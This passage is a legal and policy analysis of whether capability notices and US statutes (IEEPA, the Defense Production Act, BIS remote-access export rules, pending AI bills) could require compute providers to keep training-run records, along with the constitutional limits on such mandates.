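| Cost | Carriers generally pay for newer equipment | Britain must contribute something, and Australia normally covers reasonable costs |
| Conflict abroad | The duties concern service in the United States | A notice can require changes that affect users in other countries |

The best reason to use notices is that they can be tailored to each company. A British minister can examine one company's network and ask only for what is missing. A general law has to describe a whole industry in advance, and CALEA's definition of a carrier went out of date as people moved from telephones to internet services. Notices also help the government avoid spending money on equipment that investigators may never need. The FBI spent money this way on many switches.

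Notices should be faster when the company agrees with them, but the Apple case shows that they can be very slow when it does not. CALEA's delays came mostly from designing and paying for the features, whereas Apple and the government have spent much of their time arguing about secrecy. A public order would have removed that part of the dispute.

Secrecy also makes unfair treatment hard to detect. Apple complains that the government singled it out, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing which other companies have received notices and what those notices require. Under CALEA, a carrier could compare its duties with a competitor's by reading the same statute and standard.

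The international conflict in the Apple case came from the scope of the duty. A US law requiring access to foreign customers' encrypted files could cause the same conflict. But a public law gives other governments a chance to object before companies have to comply. In Britain, US officials were objecting to a demand that the Home Office would not confirm it had made.

### Whether these laws could cover compute

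Cloud providers probably fall within both countries' definitions. The British act treats a service as a telecommunications service if it facilitates the "creation, management or storage of communications" that customers may transmit over a network, and it defines communications to include data of any kind. A customer who uploads training data to a rented cluster seems to be using such a service, even if the provider mainly sells computation.

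The British definition of an operator may also cover a laboratory that uses only its own data center. It includes anyone who controls a telecommunication system at least partly in the UK, even a private network of the kind CALEA excludes. The laboratory could still argue that its cluster exists to compute rather than to transmit communications.

The 10,000-person threshold is poorly suited to compute providers, because a specialist AI cloud might serve only a few hundred companies and so escape the interception obligations, however much computing it sold. The threshold does not apply to the communications data obligations, which are more relevant to usage records.

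Australia's law covers anyone who provides an electronic service with users in Australia, as well as some makers of software and equipment. It would probably cover an AI cloud provider with Australian customers.

The purposes of these laws are a greater obstacle. A British capability notice must help a company respond to surveillance warrants or authorizations for communications data. That data includes information about what someone did on a telecommunication system and when, so a record that a customer ran 20,000 chips for three months could plausibly qualify. However, an agency can normally obtain the data only for a specific investigation or operation, on grounds such as national security or crime. It could ask about a suspected chip smuggler but could not use the power to regulate AI development generally.

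An Australian capability notice must support enforcement of the law on serious offenses or protect national security, and training a large model is not an offense in itself. The act, which was not written to supervise an industry, also bars capability notices from requiring interception features or the retention of telecommunications data, because separate laws cover those.

Britain also has a broader instrument, the national security notice, which lets a minister, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval, require an operator in the UK to take any steps the minister considers necessary for national security. A government might try to use it to make a cloud company keep training records, or even stop a dangerous workload. But a minister cannot use it mainly to obtain something that requires a warrant. There appears to be no public example of its use for AI compute, and a secret power this broad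 would be a poor basis for routine regulation.

### A notice for training records

Suppose Parliament passed a separate law that let a minister order one cloud company to keep records of large training runs. The notice could use British procedures without relying on the definition of communications data. It might contain these terms:

- **Customers covered:** Anyone whose rented chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in a quarter at full speed. For chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, this is about 2.8 million chip-hours.
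- **Records:** The customer's verified identity, its linked accounts, the type and number of chips, the times it used them, and any utilization readings the provider already takes.
- **Exclusions:** Code, training data, model weights and encryption keys.
- **Storage:** The provider keeps the records for two years and then deletes them.
- **Access:** An authority needs separate permission to ask about a named customer.
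- **Timetable and cost:** The provider has three months to begin, and the government pays for storage beyond what billing already requires.
- **Expiry:** The notice ends after two years unless the minister renews it with independent approval.

The notice would probably be proportionate, because providers already collect most of this information. The minister would still have to show that the notice was necessary. If the company already kept identical records for tax or billing, an ordinary duty to preserve them on request might be enough.

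If a developer split a large run among several providers, one provider's records would also understate the total compute used. The authority could send notices to the other providers, but only if it knew the developer was using them.

Separate notices could also produce inconsistent totals. If one notice required a provider to assume 40% utilization and another required 30%, the same 70 million chip-hours would count as about 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP at the first company and 7.6 × 10^25 at the second. Customers could then choose the provider whose formula gave the lower figure. To get comparable records, an authority would have to put identical terms in every notice, and a general rule would be simpler.

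Notices are more suitable for a problem that only one company has. For instance, a laboratory with an unusual data center might need a custom meter. A regulator could also test a new reporting method at one provider before imposing it on the rest. In both cases, the government would have to reconsider the arrangement when the notice expired.

### What secrecy would do to trust and standards

A secret notice would make even this modest duty look suspicious. Customers who learned that a provider had received an order could not tell whether it concerned chip-hours or access to their models. If the provider could not correct false rumors, developers with valuable weights might move to another company or country. Companies that had received no notice would have a commercial reason to say so, and customers might then take a competitor's silence as a sign that it had received one.

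The risk is smaller for usage records than it was for Apple's backups, because customers already expect a cloud company to know how much they bought. Publishing the notice would therefore do the government little harm. A developer planning a secret training run might avoid the named provider, but it would not learn whether an authority was investigating it. The government could disclose the provider's capability to answer questions about usage while keeping individual questions secret where secrecy helps an investigation.

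Secrecy would also weaken technical standards. The British regulations allow a notice to require an industry standard for delivering data, but outsiders cannot check which standard a secret notice uses or how well the company follows it. If a provider's engineers learned through complying with a notice that a formula had failed, they could not tell a standards committee. Independent researchers could not test the method or challenge it the way privacy groups challenged parts of the J-Standard.

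A compute law could combine the two approaches by setting public record-keeping rules for all large providers and reserving notices for unusual systems. The regulator would publish each notice's requirements, redacting only details that would help an intruder. Another provider with the same kind of system could then ask why its own duties were different.

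## Whether US law allows such a mandate

No US official can order a compute provider to maintain a capability, as a British minister can order a cloud company to do under an existing statute. US agencies can already require some reports about computing, mostly when the customer is foreign. Congress could probably go much further and impose a general duty on large providers under its power to regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution would probably permit a law limited to customers' identities and usage totals, but a law that forced providers to decrypt data would face serious constitutional challenges.

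Four existing powers come closest to supporting a mandate without new legislation.

| Power | What an agency can require | Whose computing it concerns | Does it support a duty to build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Records, reports and restrictions on dealings in which a foreign person has an interest | Foreign customers | Only weakly, beyond identity checks and record-keeping |
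| Defense Production Act | Reports, records and inspections that serve the act's defense purposes | Foreign and domestic customers, and companies' own clusters | Record-keeping, but not new technology |
| Export-control law | Licenses for advanced chips sent abroad or used there | Mainly companies based in China and other restricted countries | Indirectly, as a condition of a license |
| FCC's power under CALEA | Interception capabilities | Carriers' subscribers, not compute customers | Yes, but not for compute |

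### Emergency economic powers

IEEPA, enacted in 1977, lets the president regulate or block dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The act also expressly allows the president to require people to keep records of such dealings and report them.

In Executive Order 13984, issued on January 19, 2021, President Trump used IEEPA to direct the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud companies. He was responding to hackers who rented American servers, not to AI training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 later added reports on training runs, and the department's 2024 proposal included both.

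*Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch and Fist, 2024) describes how the training reports would have worked. A provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run if the model could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates, how the customer protected the model's weights, and the customer's training practices. Sharing those practices with the cloud company is awkward because it is often a competitor.

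Under the proposal, the department could also order providers to restrict a foreign customer with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or every customer in a country where such activity was common. A restriction would end after 365 days unless the department extended it. Providers would have 180 days to comply. That would be too slow to interrupt a dangerous training run like the one in the earlier example, which took about 145 days.

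When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports but left his own 2021 order in place. The department does not appear to have finalized any part of the proposed rule. It could probably still finalize the identity-check requirement, but would need a new presidential order or another legal basis to require the training reports.

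In February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not let the president impose tariffs. The ruling does little to weaken the legal basis for a reporting rule, because IEEPA explicitly mentions records and reports. It is a bigger problem for a duty to redesign data centers, which would have to rest on general words such as "regulate" and "compel".

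The president also may not use IEEPA to restrict the exchange of "informational materials" across borders. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exception to block restrictions on TikTok. A foreign customer might argue that model weights and training data count as informational materials. The argument would be stronger against an order to cut off service than against a requirement to report usage, which would not restrict any exchange.

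IEEPA's largest gap concerns domestic AI. If an American laboratory trains a model in its own data center with no foreign partner, there is no foreign interest in the property, and the danger does not come from abroad. A provider might have to check American customers' identities to confirm they are not foreign, but the act would not support requiring routine reports on what those customers train.

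### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry to support national defense. Section 705 allows the government to obtain reports, require record-keeping and inspect property when it needs the information to administer or enforce the act. This power applies even when no foreign customer is involved.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for a separate part of Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests, and companies with very large clusters to report their clusters' locations and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter. Trump's revocation of the order also ended the president's instruction to collect these reports, but it did not change the statute, so a later president could try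 again.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the best existing basis for a duty to keep chip-hour records on domestic training. It covers laboratories that run their own chips as well as cloud companies. But the information has to serve the act's purposes, such as assessing whether industry can meet defense needs. A survey of the country's large clusters fits that purpose reasonably well, and better than permanent supervision of AI safety would. The section doesn't let an agency order a company to install meters or a remote off switch. Congress's 2018 renewal of the power ran only to September 30, 2025, so any new rule would depend on later extensions.

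### Export controls and rented chips

Export-control law has recently moved closer to regulating compute itself. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip exports by renting the same chips in third countries. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

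Under the rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits per operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would exceed the threshold. Together, those chips can perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, they would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and over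 a year for 10^25. The threshold is therefore much too low to single out frontier training, but the rule is meant to deny computing power to particular countries' companies.

The rule requires a chip seller to obtain information about how a data center checks its customers' identities, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. A foreign data center that wants chips therefore has a strong reason to keep good records, even if no US agency contacts it.

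According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data center may also need authorization if it starts using chips it has already installed to serve restricted companies above the threshold. Data centers that already do so have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a license.

Computing used only to recommend products or content, as an online shop does, is excepted. To use the exception, a data center operator has to establish what its customer's workload is for. None of the classifiers tested in 2026 could distinguish a shopping recommendation from a chatbot's answer, so the operator would probably have to rely on the customer's description or inspect the workload.

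The rule mainly requires checks and records rather than new technology. BIS could add technical requirements through license conditions, such as allowing an export only if the chip can report its location. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 similarly offered broad authorizations to data center companies that met security and reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including an authorization for data centers.

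License conditions would still not cover most computing in the United States. The National Law Review's first article points out that chips installed in the country have not been exported, so the rule doesn't by its terms cover computing rented there. It doesn't apply to a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, or to an American company training a dangerous model there.

BIS may also have exceeded its authority. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the seller does not ship or transmit anything controlled to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. The bureau can reply that it is regulating the use of exported chips, and that export rules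 already treat some changes of use abroad as transfers. This reply is reasonable for new shipments but weaker when a data center needs a license to continue a service that BIS used to consider unregulated.

BIS now says a 2023 rule has always required a license to export chips to a data center if a restricted company would use more than half of the computing power. Companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice would have a good argument that they had no fair warning.

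### The FCC and the end of deference

Of these agencies, only the FCC has explicit power to enforce a duty to build surveillance capabilities, but it would have to stretch CALEA to cover compute. Its extension of the act to broadband survived a challenge in *American Council on Education v. FCC* partly because courts then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute.

The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, though an agency's view may still persuade judges, especially if it has been consistent. The Court left earlier decisions in force, so broadband remains covered by CALEA. But the FCC could not expect the same deference if it tried to extend the act to cloud computing. In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright* when it rejected the FCC's attempt to regulate broadband as a telecommunications service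 under a different statute, and renting out AI chips is even less like telephone service than broadband is.

The ruling also weakens the BIS rule, because the bureau has changed its position on remote access. However, Congress exempted export-control decisions from much of the law usually used to challenge agencies. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its statutory authority, but it would have fewer grounds to sue.

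Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. A compute law could let a regulator set the reporting threshold, as long as the law stated the threshold's purpose. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a broad delegation of power to the FCC because Congress had given the agency enough guidance. A law that required a regulator to cover clusters able to complete a specified training run within 90 days would give much clearer guidance than many existing statutes.

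### What Congress is considering

Several bills would regulate access to chips or the development of AI. The table shows where they stood around the beginning of December 2026.

| Bill | Who would have the duty | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Companies that provide remote access to controlled chips | Extend export-control law to access through the cloud | Not enacted |
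| AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip sellers and companies that provide remote access | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote access to them | Possible addition to the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Chip exporters and, in practice, chip makers | Require location verification for exported chips | Possible addition to the defense bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of frontier models | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside review, and allow emergency orders | In a House committee, with changes under discussion |
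| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies covered by the bill that run AI systems | Require a means of shutting those systems down | Planned for the next Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI developers | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in September 2026 |

None of these would create a general duty for US compute providers to record and report large workloads. The closest ones concern foreign access, and the broader safety bills regulate developers.

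The Chip Security Act resembles section 106 of CALEA because it would require the hardware industry to supply a feature the government wants. As introduced in 2025, the bill would make the Commerce Department require location verification, using whatever techniques were feasible, before advanced chips could leave the country. This would be a capability mandate, though only for exported chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, though lawmakers were still circulating revised wording.

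The AI Kill Switch Act's wording is the closest to CALEA's. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) quotes its requirement that companies "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. As under CALEA, the capability would exist before any order, but a cabinet official would decide when to use it, rather than a judge, who approves wiretaps.

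According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, including internal use, if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The order would go to the developer. If the developer refused to comply, the government might need the compute provider to enforce the order, so the bill would work better if it also required compute providers to carry out valid orders.

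Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with a discussion draft in June 2026 that would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split the draft into eleven bills and that the FRONTIER Act followed on July 23. Lau and colleagues report that by late November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

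California came closer than Congress to enacting a capability mandate for compute providers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to promptly shut down the resources those customers were using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, won a seat in Congress in November 2026 and now wants federal safety standards for AI.

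Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass. Bernabei and colleagues argued in 2024 that politics limits new compute rules more than technology does. That seems right for usage reports but not for tamper-resistant chip meters.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, does not fill the gap. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, and it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three largest cloud companies, did not sign it.

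### Usage records and the Fourth Amendment

In Fourth Amendment cases, courts usually ask whether the government has intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no such expectation for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Lu argues that records of computing purchases, usage logs and similar records are like those numbers, because providers collect them for ordinary business reasons. Customers would therefore have little basis to object if the government obtained them.

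Decisions about banks support her conclusion. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report large cash transactions and to keep customer records that investigators might later need. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld these duties and held that keeping the required records did not turn the banks into government agents. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that a customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in his bank's records of his account.

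These are closer precedents for compute than the telephone cases because they concern an ongoing duty to keep records about every customer. But two of the justices who upheld the reporting rules in 1974 warned that a significant extension would raise difficult constitutional questions. A quarterly report of total chip-hours is probably no more intrusive than a report of a cash deposit. A continuous feed of detailed machine readings could be the kind of extension they warned about, because an expert might infer from it how a company designs its models.

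The main challenge to the third-party doctrine is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of a mobile phone's location history, even though the telephone company holds the records. The Court stressed that people carry phones almost everywhere and do not really choose to share their movements. It called its decision narrow and left the bank and telephone cases in place. A company's chip-hours may be commercially sensitive, but they do not reveal where people go in their private lives.

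Lu published her article before the Court agreed in January 2026 to hear *Chatrie v. United States*. That case concerns geofence warrants, which make a company search its users' location records to find out who was near a crime. Any compute law would have to account for the outcome, particularly if it let an authority search all customers' records to find those above a threshold. Like a geofence search, such a search would start without a named suspect, but it would examine much less personal information.

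Lu focuses on customers' privacy and providers' free speech, but providers also have Fourth Amendment rights in their own business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The city could require hotels to keep the registers, but it could not punish them for refusing an inspection without first giving them a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand.

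In 2019, a federal judge went further in *Airbnb v. City of New York*, temporarily blocking a city rule that required home-rental platforms to submit monthly information about their hosts and bookings. The judge found that such a sweeping demand for business records was probably an unreasonable search. One trial judge's preliminary ruling carries much less weight than the Supreme Court's decisions on banks. Still, it suggests that a law requiring reports on every cloud customer would be easier to attack than one limited to a few very large users and a short list of facts. The provider should be able to go to court over an individual query before it faces a penalty.

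### When a provider becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict searches that private companies conduct for their own reasons. But if the government makes a company search its customers' data, a court may treat the company as a government agent. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse, which online platforms must report if they find them but do not have to look for. Appeals courts have generally held that this duty to report does not turn platforms that search voluntarily into government agents.

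For compute providers, this favors a duty to report facts they already know. Requiring them to search training data or model files for signs of malicious use is much riskier. Lu notes that providers' existing terms prohibit some harmful activities, so a company could claim a business reason for checking. That claim would be hard to believe if the company began reading customers' files only after Congress required it to.

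The legality of a requirement to classify workloads could depend on the data the classifier uses. If it used only billing records and power readings that the provider already had, the government could rely on the third-party doctrine and the bank cases. If the classifier had to inspect code in a customer's machine, the customer would have a much stronger Fourth Amendment claim.

Appeals courts disagree on whether the government may open a file without a warrant when a platform's software has flagged it but no employee has looked at it. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits found that investigators went beyond the company's search, while the Fifth and Sixth Circuits allowed them to rely on a match with a known image. An automated flag on a compute workload is less reliable than such a match, so an authority would probably need a warrant before examining the workload's code or data.

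Providers could not easily solve this by getting customers' consent through their terms of service. Lu finds that courts disagree on whether such terms remove privacy rights. One court held that a customer had agreed to searches by accepting Microsoft's terms, but the Sixth Circuit held that emails are no less private when a provider has the right to access them. The three largest cloud companies say in their terms that customers control their own data, and do not say that they will search it for the police.

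### Encrypted data

Lu argues that customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in encrypted cloud data because they have deliberately locked it away. She compares encryption to a locked container, which police generally cannot open without a warrant. Fourth Amendment scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language. On his view, if investigators lawfully obtain a scrambled message, deciphering it is not a separate search. Citing other scholars, Lu responds that anyone can learn a language, whereas only someone with the key can read well-encrypted data.

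Kerr's objection matters less for compute because it concerns messages the government already holds lawfully. Files in a customer's cloud account may have constitutional protection whether or not the customer encrypts them. The Sixth Circuit protected ordinary email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) without relying on encryption. A customer could therefore make a strong privacy claim about stored code and data even if the argument over encryption remains unsettled.

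The harder problem for Lu is that the Fourth Amendment mainly limits searches, not capabilities. A law could require a provider to be able to decrypt data but allow it to do so only under a warrant. Customers might then have no unlawful search to challenge until someone used the capability without proper authority. Because of this distinction, on which CALEA also rests, a constitutional objection to the capability itself has to rely mainly on other parts of the Constitution.

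### Compelled reports and compelled code

The other objection Lu identifies comes from the First Amendment, which also protects people from being forced to speak. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 decision, courts allow the government to require some commercial disclosures if they are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A report that a customer used 70 million chip-hours would probably pass, but a report that a customer's model could be used for cyberattacks might not, because the provider would have to judge something it cannot properly see.

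The Ninth Circuit's later decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) supports that distinction. The court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because those reports required opinions on contested subjects. A compute law could avoid the problem by requiring providers to report chips, hours and names, and leaving a public authority to judge what they mean.

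Lu's argument against decryption tools is more ambitious. Since the 1990s, courts have recognized some computer code as speech, including encryption software that academics wrote to share ideas. She reasons that a cloud company's encryption expresses its commitment to privacy, so forcing the company to write a backdoor would make it contradict that message. A court would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to pursue a compelling purpose by narrow means. Lu thinks a general backdoor would fail this test because it would expose every customer to catch a few who could evade it by encrypting their own data.

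The argument's weak point is its claim that the backdoor is speech. Lu acknowledges that courts distinguish expressive code from code that only makes a machine work, and that several commentators put compelled backdoors in the second group. A customer would never read the decryption software, and the company could publicly criticize the law that required it. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed the government to make law schools host military recruiters, even though the schools had to send some emails and notices, because the law mainly regulated conduct. A government lawyer could argue that a decryption duty also mainly regulates conduct.

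CALEA is evidence against Lu's view. Manufacturers have had to offer interception software since the 1990s, and no court appears to have struck down the act as compelled speech. The absence of such a ruling does not mean a court has upheld the act, however, and CALEA avoids the hardest case by not requiring carriers to decrypt communications when they lack the keys.

The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also makes strict scrutiny less certain. The Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. It assumed that the First Amendment applied but used a less demanding test, partly because Congress's concern about foreign access to Americans' data did not depend on what anyone said. The government could argue that a decryption mandate does not depend on content either. Even under the less demanding test, the government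 would have to show that the mandate did not burden much more speech than necessary, and its ability to use usage records and demands to the developer instead would weaken that case.

Lu's conclusion about usage records therefore rests on stronger precedent than her conclusion about decryption. Courts might strike down a general backdoor mandate, but they have not settled the question, so it would be safer for Congress to write a clear exemption for encrypted data into the statute than to rely on the courts to protect it.

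### Property and stop orders

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. This requirement could raise a law's cost but would not necessarily prevent Congress from passing it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may have to pay if it breaks a promise to keep them confidential. A detailed record of a developer's computing might qualify as a trade secret. A law that kept reports confidential from the start would reduce the risk to developers and the chance of a successful claim for compensation.

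Requiring providers to host a government-owned meter in their data centers might be a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court held that making a landlord accept a cable company's permanent installation was a taking, even though the equipment was small. A duty to buy and run a meter that the provider owned would look more like an ordinary safety rule, such as a requirement to install smoke detectors. Courts normally judge such rules by their economic effect and the owner's reasonable expectations, and a modest reporting cost would rarely amount to a taking.

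Because an order to stop a workload would interrupt a lawful business, due process would normally require the government to give the company notice and a hearing first. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterward. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a power to halt mining immediately if it endangered the public, since the operator could quickly seek review. A power to stop AI workloads could follow the same pattern, with a short time limit on each order and a fast appeal. Both the provider and the customer should be able to appeal, because the provider may have little reason to fight for one customer's workload.
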